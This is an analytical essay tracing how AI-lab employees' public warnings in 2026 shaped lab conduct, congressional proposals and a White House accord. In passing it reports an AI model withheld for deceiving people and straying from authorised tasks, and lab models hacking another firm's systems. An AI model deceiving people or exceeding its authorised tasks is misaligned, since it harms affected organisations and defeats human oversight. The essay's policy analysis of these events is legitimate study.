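The July letter was about AI systems that build better AI systems. The signatories thought these might soon speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country would slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reprinted the text and praised it for separating this request from a call to slow down, because people could sign even if they thought a slowdown was premature.

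Of the first 1,134 signatories, 867 gave their names and 267 stayed anonymous, according to akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of that day's list. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI in protest in 2024, signed as an employee of Anthropic.

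One observer compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn and found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The OpenAI staff who brought Altman back in 2023 had threatened to leave, but the 2026 signatories made no threats and addressed Washington rather than their managers. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so it is not a test of whether insiders can sway a reluctant employer.

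Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, accused the signatories of playing down the danger. They had opened by saying that AI could help create a much better future. Soares replied that experts disagreed over whether the chance of destroying civilisation was 2–20% or above 90%, and that engineers with such doubts about a bridge would close it. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but thought the vagueness was necessary to get so many important signatures.

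The letter's vagueness brought together people who wanted different things. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while another OpenAI employee wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping," and called it the first letter of its kind that seemed reasonable. This may be a small example of the radical flank effect, since earlier demands for a pause could have made a request for "pacing" look moderate. But the employee's stated reason was that the letter asked the government for something the labs could not do alone.

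The letter had a modest effect on officials. On 4 August Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, endorsed it by name (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026), but he wanted mandatory rules, which the signatories hadn't requested. The closest match to their request is a hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced in September around a Chinese state visit. Amodei welcomed it, but nobody has shown that the letter led to it. A hotline would help governments respond to an accident, but it wouldn't let them slow AI development.

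### A resignation reaches Congress

Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text. On 8 September, he posted on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had left Anthropic after four months and given up his shares in the company.

Researchers still at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there and puts the risk of extinction above 10% within a decade, said Coxon was right. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction could come in the next few years.

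Three days later, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026), a Reuters report, quoted Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona as saying Washington needed to "wake up".

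The members agreed on the urgency but not on what to do:

- Ted Lieu, a Californian Democrat, promoted a bipartisan bill that would make developers build a human-operated "kill switch" into their systems.
- Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill with Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
- Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, an idea that Lieu had also put privately to Democratic leaders.
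- Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked for "prudent policymaking" that would let AI flourish.

Coxon's warning included no specific demand, so each member of Congress could answer it with an existing proposal. Lieu already had his bill, and Sanders said his would come "soon", which suggests he was already working on it. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon's post, which more than 100 million people had viewed within days, with uniting three senators from opposite sides of the debate behind one bill. Cruz was already pointing to legislation on catastrophic risk that same week. Senators seldom agree on a text in three days, so the post more likely added urgency to talks that had begun earlier.

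One senior Democrat on a House committee thought Coxon was wrong. The lawmaker told Solender anonymously that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Many other members may have felt the same without saying so. Yet the lawmaker supported a select committee, partly to avoid devoting staff time to the subject. A warning can therefore help build support for a new committee even among people who don't believe it.

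The people who controlled the House calendar did much less. The House had four working days left before a six-week recess and the November elections. Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres and gave no sign of wanting broader rules for AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, hadn't decided whether to create the select committee if his party won a majority.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

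On Saturday, four days after Coxon's post, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face incident, and said that less severe ones had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable system with similar faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

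His plan had three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators permanent access to check its safety practices, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help because some cooperation may be legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for its rivals.

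Amodei still rejected a pause. He thought the 2023 demand for one had made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, like trying to learn human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show many of the faults that researchers need to study, so he thought an extra year or two would now be valuable. This reasonably explains why he changed his mind, but it doesn't refute the whole 2023 case for a pause, because campaigners also wanted time to write rules and set up regulators, which doesn't require a capable model.

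Altman and Musk backed him the same day, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). So did Hassabis, who had said at Davos that he would probably support a pause if everyone joined. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) called it a rare moment of agreement among the labs but warned that other forces were still pushing them to go faster.

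Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had already spoken out against tight controls on AI, although his chief scientist had signed the July letter. His dissent matters because if four labs slowed down while Meta sped up, they would soon have a reason to speed up again.

Coxon's resignation may have prompted Amodei's essay, since the timing fits, but it isn't one of the two reasons Amodei gives, and he had signed the July letter six weeks before it. OpenAI's leaders had been moving in the same direction. Axios reported in late July that Altman had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), posted two days before Coxon resigned, quotes Pachocki as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace" until the labs shared safety standards.

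The resignation could still have affected when the essay appeared. Amodei had to answer a former employee whose account his own head of alignment research had just confirmed in public, and Anthropic recruits people partly on its reputation for caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published that November, he described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and wrote that rivals then took more interest in those practices. That is a lab head's own evidence that staff have influence through hiring. Coxon may have brought the essay forward by days or weeks, but he probably didn't determine its argument. A draft of the essay from August would settle the question.

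### Evaluators inside the labs

The promise to give evaluators access was specific enough for outsiders to check, and Anthropic has started to keep it. Nolan (2026) reported the pledge in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* on the day the essay was published. In October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

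OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

These arrangements go beyond what SB 53 requires in California. They also resemble the independent audits that Stop the AI Race had wanted since March, though those were meant to confirm that every lab had stopped. The evaluators instead check whether a lab that hasn't stopped is following its own safety rules.

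In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which used the company's internal data to estimate that its models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This supports the first of Amodei's reasons for worrying, and gives no sign that Anthropic had slowed down by October. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help competitors go faster. The company may well be right, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important point.

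On the ladder of effects, embedded evaluators have moved from a voluntary commitment to an observed change in conduct, but the labs can still end the arrangement at any time.

### The model that OpenAI held back

In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

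OpenAI's decision to give up a product launch is stronger evidence of changed conduct than any endorsement, but it is weak evidence that public warnings were effective. OpenAI attributed the decision to a failed test. Its models had also broken into another firm's systems in July, which gave it commercial and legal reasons not to release one that strayed from its instructions. According to Mowshowitz, Altman had already said on a podcast by late July that OpenAI had partly stopped work to deal with such problems.

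Insiders nevertheless made the decision possible. Jain had signed the July letter, and somebody in her position had to run the tests and persuade the company to act on the results. Such influence usually leaves no public record. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings earlier in the year, months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, similar advice failed before the incident and succeeded after it, which suggests that the incident gave the safety staff more authority.

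OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The delay therefore lasted weeks, and it affected one model rather than the company's research as a whole.

### What Washington did

President Trump said on 10 September that he wasn't worried about AI causing human extinction, and four days later he called such fears a hoax, the Associated Press reported. On 29 September he brought the industry to the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord's name matches an order he gave that day for federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence".

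Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding". It provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Amodei signed but told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

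The idea of using outside evaluators had gone from one company's promise to a White House document in 17 days, so the essay may well have influenced the text. Amodei wrote in November that the accord "advocated similar steps" to his own, but he didn't claim credit for it. Governments had already secured promises about outside testing from the labs in 2023 and 2024, though, and companies had written it into their policies. Like the White House commitments of July 2023, the accord gave officials no way to punish a company that broke its word.

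On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, 2026). It imposed no duties on the labs, but it shows the president treating the subject as a matter of national security three weeks after calling the worst fears a hoax. The incidents, the essay and the accord all came before the announcement, and any of them could have prompted it.

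Sanders and Casar introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). No earlier proposal in Congress had come so close to what PauseAI and Stop AI wanted. In November Casar named a narrower ban, covering only AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. In his second essay, published the same month, Amodei also proposed legal "speed limits" to keep AI research from becoming fully automatic, but he still opposed a halt, which he considered neither possible nor desirable.

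One of the two men had wanted a ban and the other had wanted the labs to compete on safety, but both ended up worried about the problem that the July signatories had described. This is some evidence that the insiders influenced which problem legislators chose to address, although automated research was already speeding up and would have attracted attention anyway.

By early December, Congress had passed no law to regulate frontier AI. Neither the Sanders and Casar bill nor the bipartisan Senate bill that sources had considered most likely to pass had become law, and the select committee was still a proposal for the next Congress. Three months after the panic, the warnings had not yet led Congress to enact anything, though bills seldom pass that quickly and never easily in an election year.

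### Other causes

The Hugging Face incident is the strongest rival explanation. Gottheimer cited it five weeks before Coxon posted anything. On 3 September the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called recent hacking and cheating by AI agents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). Amodei gave the incident as one of his two reasons.

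The incident can't explain everything, though. It had been public for about a week when the July letter appeared, and collecting more than a thousand signatures from competing companies probably took longer. In its endorsement, Anthropic cited research on automated AI development that it had published in June, not the incident. The incident also doesn't explain why the wave of statements from Congress began on 8 September rather than in late July. Solender dates the wave to Coxon's post. The most likely explanation is that the incident made legislators ready to believe a warning, and Coxon gave them one they could repeat.

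Elections were eight weeks away, which gave members of Congress a reason to speak but little time to legislate. Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, said Republicans should be ashamed of doing nothing for four years. But within days, British legislators, who had no stake in those elections, also called for a ban. The elections probably affected how members phrased their reactions more than whether they reacted.

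Data centres were already unpopular, and they were the only part of the AI industry that Johnson wanted to regulate that month. Their unpopularity could have made politicians more willing to criticise AI companies in general, but it is a poor explanation for the proposals for a kill switch or a ban on superintelligence, since neither would stop anyone building a data centre. Opponents of the July letter presented its signatories as allies of the campaign against data centres.

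Sacks has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it promotes fear to win rules that would hold back its competitors. The accusation has some merit. Amodei called on governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and he argued that coordinated pacing would let companies slow down without losing their commercial advantage. Anthropic was also preparing to go public at a valuation of more than $2 trillion, so it had a lot of money at stake. Many of the employees who signed the July letter presumably owned Anthropic shares.

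The charge fits the companies' behaviour better than Coxon's. He gave up his equity to speak, so he no longer stood to gain from protecting the company. The results don't look much like that sort of capture either. The accord put no legal burden on small competitors, and critics of Anthropic's draft bill complained that its rules were too weak.

### Why this resignation and not those of 2024

When Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, the press covered it widely, but Congress hardly reacted. Several differences could explain this, though some deserve more weight than others.

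Coxon made a claim about what his colleagues believed, and they confirmed it within hours or days. Anthropic could hardly reply that he was exaggerating when its serving head of alignment research had agreed with him under his own name and its chief executive had himself warned of catastrophe. In 2024, by contrast, Leike had complained about priorities and chips, which OpenAI could answer by promising more safety work, and the right to warn letter that June revealed little.

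Coxon's work on making the models more capable may also have mattered. Most of those who left OpenAI in 2024 with public criticisms had worked on safety or governance, and sceptics could reply that raising concerns was part of their job.

The larger difference is probably that in 2024 legislators had only forecasts of the danger. By September 2026 they had read about models breaking into real companies, and more than a thousand lab employees had told them that AI might soon advance faster than people could control it. Congress was already negotiating federal AI rules, so members who wanted to respond could point to existing bills.

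Pachocki's statement, public by 6 September, allows a rough comparison with Coxon's. Pachocki was far more senior, and he wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Legislators had the same incidents in mind in both cases, yet Congress reacted to Coxon, so seniority and the incidents were evidently not enough. The obvious differences are that Coxon talked about everyone dying, used plain words, and gave up his job and shares. A single comparison can't show which of these mattered most, and luck plays a part in any post that reaches 100 million views.

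The gap between 2024 and 2026 is smaller when measured by results. The resignations and leaks of 2024 contributed to Grassley's whistleblower bill and to provisions in SB 53, which became law. Coxon's resignation drew many more statements in its first week but had not led to a law by December. SB 53 became law about 16 months after Leike left, so a fair comparison would give Coxon's resignation until January 2028.

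### How outsiders used the insiders' words

Irreplaceable, a new campaign group, held a walkout in 50 cities on 20 October to demand a freeze on AI, and its event page quoted lab staff. Quoting them is an easy way for a protest group to gain credibility, because a reader who would ignore an activist's prediction of extinction may take it seriously from somebody who builds the systems. The organisers of the 2023 extinction statement relied on the same effect, but they needed lab heads to sign, while Irreplaceable could quote what employees had already written in public.

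PauseAI and Stop AI also risk citing insiders in support of demands those insiders reject. Many of the July signatories wanted only the option to slow down later, and at least one said explicitly that he or she didn't want to stop. Amodei, the most senior insider to call for a slower pace, thought a pause was undesirable. A hostile reporter could ask the quoted employees whether they agreed with the walkout's slogan, "Freeze AI", and some would say no. The risk is smaller with people like Coxon, who have left and no longer have to consider an employer.

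The insiders' warnings also helped protest groups recruit, at least in Britain, where PauseAI UK grew quickly after Coxon's post. But turnout outside OpenAI's headquarters was tiny on the day of the walkout, a few weeks after the company's chief executive had endorsed going slower.

That endorsement may have made the protesters' task harder. Before September they could accuse Altman of ignoring the danger. Afterwards they had to explain to passers-by why a company that agreed with them in principle was still training its next model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly complains that Amodei tends to assert, rather than argue, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Campaigners could answer with a more precise demand, such as a date by which a lab must publish its conditions for stopping. The walkout's organisers instead asked Congress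 for new regulation, but it was in recess until after the elections.
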